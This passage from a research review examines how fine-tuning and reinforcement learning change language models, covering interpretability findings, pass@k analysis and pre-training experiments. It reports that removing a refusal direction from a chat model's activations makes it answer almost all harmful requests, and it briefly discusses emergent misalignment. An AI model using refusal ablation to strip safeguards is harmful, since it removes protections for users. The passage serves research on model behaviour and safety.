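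The same study looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The base model's direction worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, sorting true statements about cities from false ones with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for the chat model's direction.

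The results for refusal were different. Du, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then either removed it from the chat model's activations or added it to them. The table shows how many of 100 requests the chat model refused.

| Refusal direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
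| No change made | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36 | 98 |
| Chat model | 1 | 100 |

Fine-tuning did not introduce refusal, since the base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests. But the direction associated with refusal in the base model has almost no effect on whether the chat model refuses.

### Old features in new places

A new direction could still be a combination of parts the base model already had. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of the features represent something recognisable, such as Python code. The researchers trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, allowing 100 features per activation, and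 then applied them to the chat versions.

The share of the activations that the base model's features failed to explain rose by only 7 to 8 per cent, with about 5 per cent coming from the switch from pre-training text to conversations and 2 to 3 per cent from the switch to the chat model. If fine-tuning had added many new concepts to the network, the base model's features should have done much worse.

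Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most. Only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model at such a token were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active instead of creating new ones.

In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. Removing a direction built by combining the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10, as removing the real refusal direction did. Removing one built from the base model's 64 left the share at about 70 per cent. This fits the result for Llama, where the base model's own response to harmful requests also gave little control over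 the chat model. It also suggests that much of the chat model's refusal uses features that existed before fine-tuning.

However, the substitute's cosine similarity with the real refusal direction was only 0.51, where 1 would mean the same direction, and adding it made the chat model refuse only about half of harmless requests. The rest of the real direction could be made of other old features or of something new.

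A good reconstruction doesn't rule out new features either. The list contains far more features than an activation has numbers, so a combination of old features may approximate a new one. Autoencoders trained on the chat models also did about 9 per cent better than those trained on the base models, though they had a quarter as much training data.

Other researchers use a crosscoder, which learns one list of features from the models before and after fine-tuning and can show that a feature belongs to only one of them. In earlier work, some features that seemed new were artefacts of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) corrects for much of this and still finds features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse. Manipulating these features changes the model's behaviour.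 This is the best evidence here against the view that fine-tuning only rearranges old features.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports little similarity between the features of a fine-tuning change and those of the base model. That result is weak because the paper has no comparison between two feature lists trained on the same base model, and because its fine-tuned models gave the same answers as the base model on the test prompts.

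### How much of the change matters?

Reinforcement learning seems to need only a very simple change to the weights. The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table of numbers that turns the layer's input into its output. The simplest possible change to such a table has rank 1. It detects one pattern in the input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly the input pattern is present. Two lists of numbers, one for each pattern, describe such a change completely. Singular value decomposition splits any change into a sum of rank-1 pieces, from largest to smallest:

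ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, each v is an input pattern, each u is an output pattern, and each σ is the size of its piece.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest piece of the change to each weight matrix, enlarged it to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. Across models of 7 to 32 billion weights, the modified models had on average about 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. The researchers describe this as 99 per cent of the gain, but they divided the modified model's accuracy by the fully trained model's without first subtracting the base model's accuracy from each. If a base model scored 60 per cent and the fully trained model 80, a score of 79.2 would be 99 per cent of the accuracy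 but 96 per cent of the gain. If the base model scored 75, it would be 84 per cent of the gain.

Even so, most of the improvement seems to come from this one piece. Its output pattern also moved in a nearly straight line during training, so Cai and colleagues could predict the final change from an early part of the run. With supervised fine-tuning, the changes were 10 to 100 times larger, and recovering the gain took many more pieces.

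Even a rank-1 change can hold a lot of information that the base model did not contain. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, one rank-1 piece per matrix comes to about 2.5 million numbers, or five megabytes at 16 bits each. That is thousands of times the length of the shortest programs for Olmo 3.

The models' predictions show a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used each method to train a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version learned from correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the reinforcement learning version learned from rewards for its own correct answers. For each token that a trained model wrote, they checked how high the base model had ranked it.

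| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in token rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| KL divergence from base model, MATH500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence from base model, IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Score on MATH500 (base model 60.4) | 87.8 | 77.2 |
| Score on IFEval (base model 69.2) | 70.0 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions less than supervised fine-tuning did and improved its mathematics more, without harming its ability to follow instructions. On one word problem, 15 tokens shifted in rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. For a resignation email, the numbers were 14 and 158. These are counts rather than shares of each answer's tokens, so longer answers account for part of the difference. The supervised model filled its answers with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", even when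 writing an email.

The cause may be whose text the model learns from rather than the reward. Reinforcement learning reinforces what the model already writes, whereas the supervised version had to imitate another model. Zhang and colleagues' factual-recall results, which involved training on the model's own newly generated answers, are consistent with this. Supervised fine-tuning can also be selective. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical solutions mainly shifted a small subset of its features.

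As with the URIAL study's token counts, a small shift in rank still leaves open how much the model has learned.

### Formatting and reasoning

A feature list fitted only to the base model could miss what reinforcement learning adds. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one list on the base model and all the later checkpoints together. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that was already instruction-tuned, and trained it on mathematics. Only about ten features changed much, most of them near the output. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, mathematical notation and the start of a new step or paragraph.

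Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised its strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the right format, from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5 per cent. But accuracy with the format ignored changed only modestly, so both methods had mostly improved how the model presented answers it could already work out. Du, Tang and colleagues then trained for another 2,000 steps, and accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which shows that longer training improved more than presentation.

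That improvement could still come from better use of an existing ability. After reinforcement learning, a related mathematics model solved 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

### New behaviour from old parts

A new combination of old parts can do something that none of the parts did before. The wrapper in the counting experiment is a simple example. The pre-trained model had little practice counting b and could barely do it. After fine-tuning, it used its old count of a and a few neurons to give the right count of b on strings with the shortcut. This method fails on other strings, but an equally small addition might connect two reliable abilities, as when models learned to compute f(g(x)) after learning f and g separately.

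Strengthening old features can also have unintended effects. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow, harmless task. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues explain this by the overlap between features in a network. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens similar ones, which may include harmful features. If the base model occasionally behaved in the same way, fine-tuning has changed how often the behaviour occurs, as the filtering hypothesis predicts, even though the developers had never seen it.

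Features may also be the wrong place to look for gains in reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues found that removing a small set of arithmetic features greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, but adding the same features to the base model produced only a small fraction of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model keeps up while it writes, which a fixed addition to its activations can't reproduce. They had also trained their feature list on activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing its solution.

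## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes language models much more reliable at mathematics and programming. Most of the improvement seems to come from the model more often producing solutions it could already produce. Some experiments have also found problems that a model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts before this training but solves afterward. The experiments allow different numbers of attempts and start from different models, so their data conflict less than their published conclusions do.

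### What repeated attempts measure

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem within k attempts. A large k helps distinguish a model that occasionally solves a problem from one that never does. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its pass@1 is 0.01, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 0.92. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

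pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of these selections that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@64 is 0.44. Putting the observed success rate, 2/256, into the simpler formula gives 0.39. The simpler estimate is too low on average, while the estimate from selections is right on average. When k equals n, it becomes 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

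Pass@k also sets a definite boundary for effective support. A solution with probability p has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within about 3/p attempts, so solutions with a probability of 0.3 per cent or more will reliably appear within 1,024 attempts.

### The base model catches up

The main evidence that reinforcement learning only filters what a model learned in pre-training comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement-trained versions released by other teams. They also tested two programming models and one model that takes images.

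With few attempts per problem, the RL-trained models were ahead in every comparison. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one of the trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model and still lost its lead. The base models had no solved examples in their prompts, which should have held them back, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain why they caught up.

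Lists of the solved problems show a similar pattern. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, having lost four and gained one.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They used several algorithms, including GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a standard choice for this kind of training. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, in this case eight. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If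 one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts as GRPO training continued.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 | Training problems, 256 | New Omni-MATH problems, 1 | New Omni-MATH problems, 256 | MATH500, 1 | MATH500, 256 |
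|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model solved more than twice as many problems outside its training set on a single attempt as it had before, but the number it solved within 256 attempts had barely changed. This is what we would expect if training only made the model produce solutions it could already reach more often. With further training, the model stopped solving some problems at all, including some in its training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the training set, so the losses may come from repeating a small set of problems too many times.

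Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently surpass the trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem. But in their own results, models trained with all six algorithms they compared scored within about two points of the base model at 256 attempts, and on MATH500 all six were slightly ahead. A safer conclusion is that the base model catches up, and that long training on few problems can leave the trained model behind.

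### Lucky guesses and cancelling errors

A model can give the right answer without solving the problem. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Guessing could therefore account for part of the base models' success at the largest k.

Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where a program must pass a whole set of tests, and the models without reinforcement learning caught up there too. But those models had already been fine-tuned. The mathematics comparison started from base models, but correct answers there could be guesses. The case therefore depends on combining the two results or on checking the mathematical reasoning.

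Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems whose answers the base model sometimes guessed without reasoning, which left 18. Of the six hardest they could judge, the base model had a sound solution for five and the trained model for four. The base model is therefore unlikely to be merely guessing, although six problems are very few.

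Judging whether a solution is sound is also harder than it seems. The paper prints two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning by the base model. One of them, about 900 residents and the things they own, uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel in the subtraction, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A strict marker would reject this solution, but someone checking whether the base model knows the method could reasonably accept it.

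*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another model with 8 billion weights to check each solution several times. They also read many of the solutions and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Ordinary pass@k can therefore hide an improvement in reasoning. However, the new measure relies on the checking model, which may miss errors or reject sound steps.

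### Probable text and new methods

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under its base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more probable text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own solutions. The researchers infer that the base model could already produce those lines of reasoning.

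Perplexity is a poor way to detect a rare but decisive step. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 500-token solution a probability of one in 1,000 and predicts every other token easily. That token makes the whole solution 1,000 times less likely but raises its perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent. Two problems are also too few to establish that all of a trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model.

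Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every k. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can expand what a model can do in practice. It doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is a better method than reinforcement learning, because the distilled model learned from a much larger model's solutions, while the model trained by reinforcement learning had only its own attempts and a check on the answers.

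### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to p(answer)^α, where p is the base model's probability. An α above 1 makes probable answers more probable. The paper set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

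This differs from the usual method of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With an α of 2, sharpening whole answers gives the first opening a probability of 57 per cent. Sharpening token by token squares the openings' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives the first opening only 31 per cent. Emulated fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because it also chooses an opening without taking into account the answers that could follow.

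There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution by repeated revision. The software picks a random position in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then compares the sharpened probabilities of the new and old drafts, each corrected for how likely the rewriting step was to produce that draft. If the new draft's corrected probability is higher, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new draft with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. The draft grows in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted revisions per block. The procedure never checks an answer against the solution.

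The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
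| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| After GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, sharpening whole answers gave about 87 per cent of the GRPO gain for the first model and 86 per cent for the second. Lowering the temperature alone gave 67 and 54 per cent. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent benefit in this test therefore comes from comparing it with a base model that samples too randomly. Karan and Du report even more favourable results for sharpening on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse, so it was a weak baseline.

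The sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This extra computation is needed for every response, whereas training is done once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, modifies the procedure to rewrite from positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token, since these are likely to be decision points.

Unlike reinforcement learning, sharpening also favours the base model's more probable answers whether or not they are right. If a wrong solution is three times as probable as the right one, an α of 4 makes it 81 times as probable, whereas a reward for correct answers would make the right solution more probable. The 29 problems that Du, Tang and colleagues examined may be of this kind, since the base model solved them only with random sampling. Reinforcement learning could make the model favour the right solutions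 to these problems without adding new ones, by using information about correctness that no sampling method has.

### Better execution of familiar plans

The improvement from reinforcement learning may be in how accurately the model carries out a method. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on MATH problems. Before and after training, they drew 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem at several temperatures.

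Before training, the 1.5B model's success on easy problems fell as the temperature rose, but after training the temperature made little difference. Qin and colleagues call this temperature distillation, because the model has learned to give at every temperature the answers it previously gave reliably only at low temperatures. On the test set, its success rate rose most, by about 35 percentage points, on problems it had already solved in about 60 per cent of attempts. Of the problems it had failed in all 64 attempts before training, it then solved two in a sample of the training set and none in the test set.

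The researchers then assessed planning and execution separately. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each solution contained all the essential steps and, if it did, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan. Larger models were much better at execution, and reinforcement learning improved execution more than planning. In one case, a model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", a choice with no mathematical significance. Reinforcement learning may make solutions less sensitive to arbitrary choices like this.

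These results cover school mathematics, where most problems have one standard approach. Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. They also tested an artificial task in which a model has to find its way through a tree of possible steps. In this task, however, reinforcement learning could reach solutions beyond the original limit if the model explored new actions and could apply them to problems with a similar structure.

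### Problems solved only after training

One argument that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is that a short training run may stop too early to find rare solutions, if those solutions need time to become common. *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known source for this argument. According to *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), *ProRL* provides evidence that long training can bring out qualitatively new strategies even in fairly small models.

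*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5B model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and engineering, and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The researchers kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model but periodically replaced the reference with a newer version of the model. With a fixed reference, the penalty limits how much training can raise the ratio of a right answer's probability to a wrong one's. Each replacement lets training raise that ratio again by the same factor, so if one stage can multiply it by 1,000, two stages can multiply it by a million.

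Long training can therefore find solutions that would stay rare after a short run. But higher scores alone don't show whether the model occasionally produced those solutions before this training, and the training didn't start from a base model.

Some models seem to acquire an ability suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made almost no progress on artificial programming tasks for a long time, then quickly learned to pass all the tests. The same happened with simulations of bouncing balls and with a 14B model from another family. The researchers take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures.

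A sudden rise can also come from gradual amplification. In a simplified model where one adjustable number determines the probability p of a correct solution, basic reinforcement learning increases p at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent then takes about 38 times as long as going from 10 to 50 per cent. The success rate looks flat for most of the run and then rises sharply, even though the model could produce the solution from the start. To show that training discovered a solution, researchers need to check whether the original model produces it in a large number of attempts.

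In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), researchers picked out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable, both in a set similar to the training problems and in a separate benchmark. Overall pass@256 didn't show this gain, because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training went on. Some of the gains could be luck, since a problem that the model has a one in 500 chance of solving on each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of being solved in the next 256. The researchers analysed this sampling noise separately. They also raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks by restricting which problems the model learned from.

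This weakens the argument from the crossover, because a model can learn to solve some new problems even if the total number it can solve falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash?* that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. In some trained models, next-token choices became less predictable while final answers became more uniform, so varied wording is a poor sign of varied solutions.

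### Reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning

Whether the range of solutions grows or shrinks may depend on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies during training. They trained each copy separately with reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning, and with both in sequence.

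Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of a copy pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2 to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well on single attempts as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions. It also raised pass@32 considerably. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities, and that the narrowing others had observed is largely a result of the supervised stage before it. Qin and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which fits this explanation.

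Their highest k was 32, which is too low to support the conclusion about expansion. Raising a success rate from 1 to 10 per cent is enough to lift pass@32 from 28 to 97 per cent, and the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed more than 32 attempts to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

The claim about supervised fine-tuning also has a counterexample. Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs started from base models with no supervised stage, and the trained models still lost their lead at large k. The two findings could be compatible if Qwen's pre-training had some of the same effects as supervised fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues suspect.

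Other results from the same experiments show that reinforcement learning has limits on its own and depends on what the model learned in pre-training. When Bansal and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, it beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning was less effective from the start. Enlarging the model to 4 billion weights raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning, whereas adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pre-training increased that gain substantially. Results from the earliest copies were also unreliable, because some runs did not improve at all and the published scores exclude them.

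### Rare, out of reach or impossible

No number of failures proves that a solution is impossible. If a model fails 1,024 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would have a 1 per cent chance of appearing in those attempts.

Such a solution would also be of little use, because finding it would take 100,000 attempts on average, or 100 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per attempt, and the user would need a way to recognise it. If training makes the same solution appear in half of all attempts, most people would say, correctly, that the model had gained an ability. A strict defender of the filtering hypothesis could say, also correctly, that training had only changed how often the solution appears.

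Li and Liu try to settle the matter by asking what a model can reach within a stated budget. Training that makes reachable behaviour more reliable is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They call this a free-energy view, after the quantity in physics that balances energy against disorder, because training balances a reward or a set of examples against staying close to the base model. They distinguish four situations:

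- The model already behaves as desired most of the time, and either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can stabilise the behaviour.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up with enough attempts, so rewards can make it common.
- The model would have to pass through a series of improbable steps, and ordinary sampling hardly ever completes them.
- The model has no practical route to the behaviour without new information, different tools or further pre-training.

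As an example of the third situation, suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It completes the solution once in 10 billion attempts on average. A reward for the final answer is therefore useless, because the model almost never receives it. If a program can check each step before the model continues, the model needs only about 100 single-step attempts on average to finish. Li and Liu would attribute the new ability to the search and the checking, and say that reinforcement learning makes the result permanent.

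They also point out that a common comparison in this debate is unfair. Reinforcement learning may beat supervised fine-tuning simply because it selects successful attempts. A fairer test would compare it with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, after a program has removed the wrong ones.

Li and Liu's criterion makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't specify how many attempts to allow. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 counts as created if the budget is 1,000 attempts and as elicited if it is a million. They accept that reachability depends on the budget, the sampling method and the way of judging answers, and they offer no single way to measure it. Their paper contains no experiments, so it offers a way to classify results but no new evidence about which situation is most common.

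*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues mathematically that coverage, the probability that the pre-trained model assigns to high-quality responses, is necessary and sufficient for fine-tuning to succeed. The paper argues the same for best-of-N, in which software draws N answers and keeps the best. The usual measure of pre-training is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct text, which can be a poor guide to coverage.

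An invented example shows why. One model gives the right answer to every problem a probability of 1 per cent. Another gives the right answer a probability of 100 per cent on half the problems and 0.01 per cent on the other half. Their average log-probabilities are the same, but within 500 attempts the first model solves about 99 per cent of the problems and the second about 52 per cent. The first is therefore a much better candidate for reinforcement learning. In practice, Bansal and colleagues found that copies with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This supports the filtering hypothesis to the extent that reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes gives right answers, but it doesn't imply that the trained model can do only what the base model did often.

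### Small runs and large ones

Leading developers generally don't publish how much computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, so nobody outside these companies can say exactly how their runs compare with academic ones. The size of a run matters because it determines how many attempts the model gets. In the longest GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem. If training had not changed its probability, a solution with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt would have had about a 21 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The researchers then looked for new abilities by giving the base model 256 attempts at each problem. Since training had involved about as many attempts per problem as the test, it had little chance of finding anything that the test would miss.

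With 100 times as many attempts per problem, the model would almost certainly find such a solution and could then learn from it. So the failure of academic runs to produce new solutions is weak evidence about much larger runs. But larger runs might not do better. In the same experiment, more training on the same problems reduced the number that the model could solve. Results may also differ with more varied problems. Bansal and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion weights and leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models.

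The closest published evidence at large scale comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training, which suggests that the model began to solve problems it could hardly ever solve before. It then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts kept climbing. The researchers interpret the first phase as an expansion of the model's reasoning and the second as sharpening, though they also say the newly found patterns had been dormant since pre-training. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the early rise could have come from the model producing solutions more often that it already produced rarely. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from one in 5,000 to one in 500 raises pass@1024 from 19 to 87 per cent. The plateau is easier to interpret, because it means that most of the later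 improvement came from solving the same problems more reliably.

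## What happens when the contents of pre-training are known?

When researchers choose everything a small model reads in pre-training, they can check whether an ability that appears after reinforcement learning was there before. These experiments have reproduced both results that divide researchers who work with released models. Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent on tasks that pre-training covered, but on tasks slightly beyond those, it can combine old skills into solutions the base model almost never produces. Reinforcement learning adds nothing if no attempt at the training problems succeeds.

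### What small models can settle

Developers seldom publish their pre-training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) point out that the developers of Qwen, the model family that most studies of reinforcement learning use, have not disclosed its synthetic mathematics and programming data. If a Qwen base model fails a problem a thousand times and solves it after reinforcement learning, nobody outside the company can tell whether the solution is new or resembles something in its pre-training data.

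Researchers who train a model from scratch can leave a kind of problem out of pre-training. If the model later solves such problems, they know it isn't recalling them from pre-training. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they chose which letters a model learned to count.

Building models from scratch makes these experiments less realistic. The models in this section have between 100 million and 1 billion weights, except in one study of ordinary web text, and most of their training data consists of school mathematics or artificial puzzles. A large model has many more skills that training could combine, so a small model's failure is weak evidence about large ones. A small model's success shows that reinforcement learning can have a particular effect, but not how often it has that effect in a commercial model.

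### One format crowds out the others

Zhao and colleagues pre-trained their models on mathematical documents and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with Python programs as solutions. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and recorded the format of every answer.

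A model with 150 million weights, pre-trained on all three datasets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy on single attempts also rose most during that pass. Towards the end of training, it solved slightly fewer problems within 64 attempts than it had earlier. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some prose answers and prevented this decline, while accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same.

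The format that becomes dominant during reinforcement learning need not be the one the base model used most. In another run, the base model wrote 62 per cent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the base model's mixture of formats stayed about the same, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant, even though TinyGSM's answers had been more accurate at the start. The final model was less accurate than the one from the run without the doubling. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure of reinforcement learning.

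The format a model settles on also depends on its size. A model with 1 billion weights, pre-trained on the same three datasets, settled on prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and was at first less accurate than TinyGSM's format. This is an example of a problem with emulated fine-tuning, where a small model's behaviour delta can push a large model towards a strategy that suits only the small one.

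Choosing a format accounts for only part of the improvement. The next table shows how the larger models did on MATH-500, a harder test than the GSM8K questions they had trained on. The majority vote takes the most common of 64 answers.

| Solved problems in pre-training | Single attempt, before | Single attempt, after | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
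| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% | 22.6% | 26.0% |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 46.2% | 52.8% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 54.6% |

Majority-vote accuracy improved by 3 to 7 points, so reinforcement learning must have changed the most common answer on some problems, not just made it more common. That doesn't require a new skill, because the right answer may already have been a close second. The choice of pre-training data had a much larger effect than reinforcement learning. Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the base model's score by almost 29 points, and reinforcement learning then added about 10.

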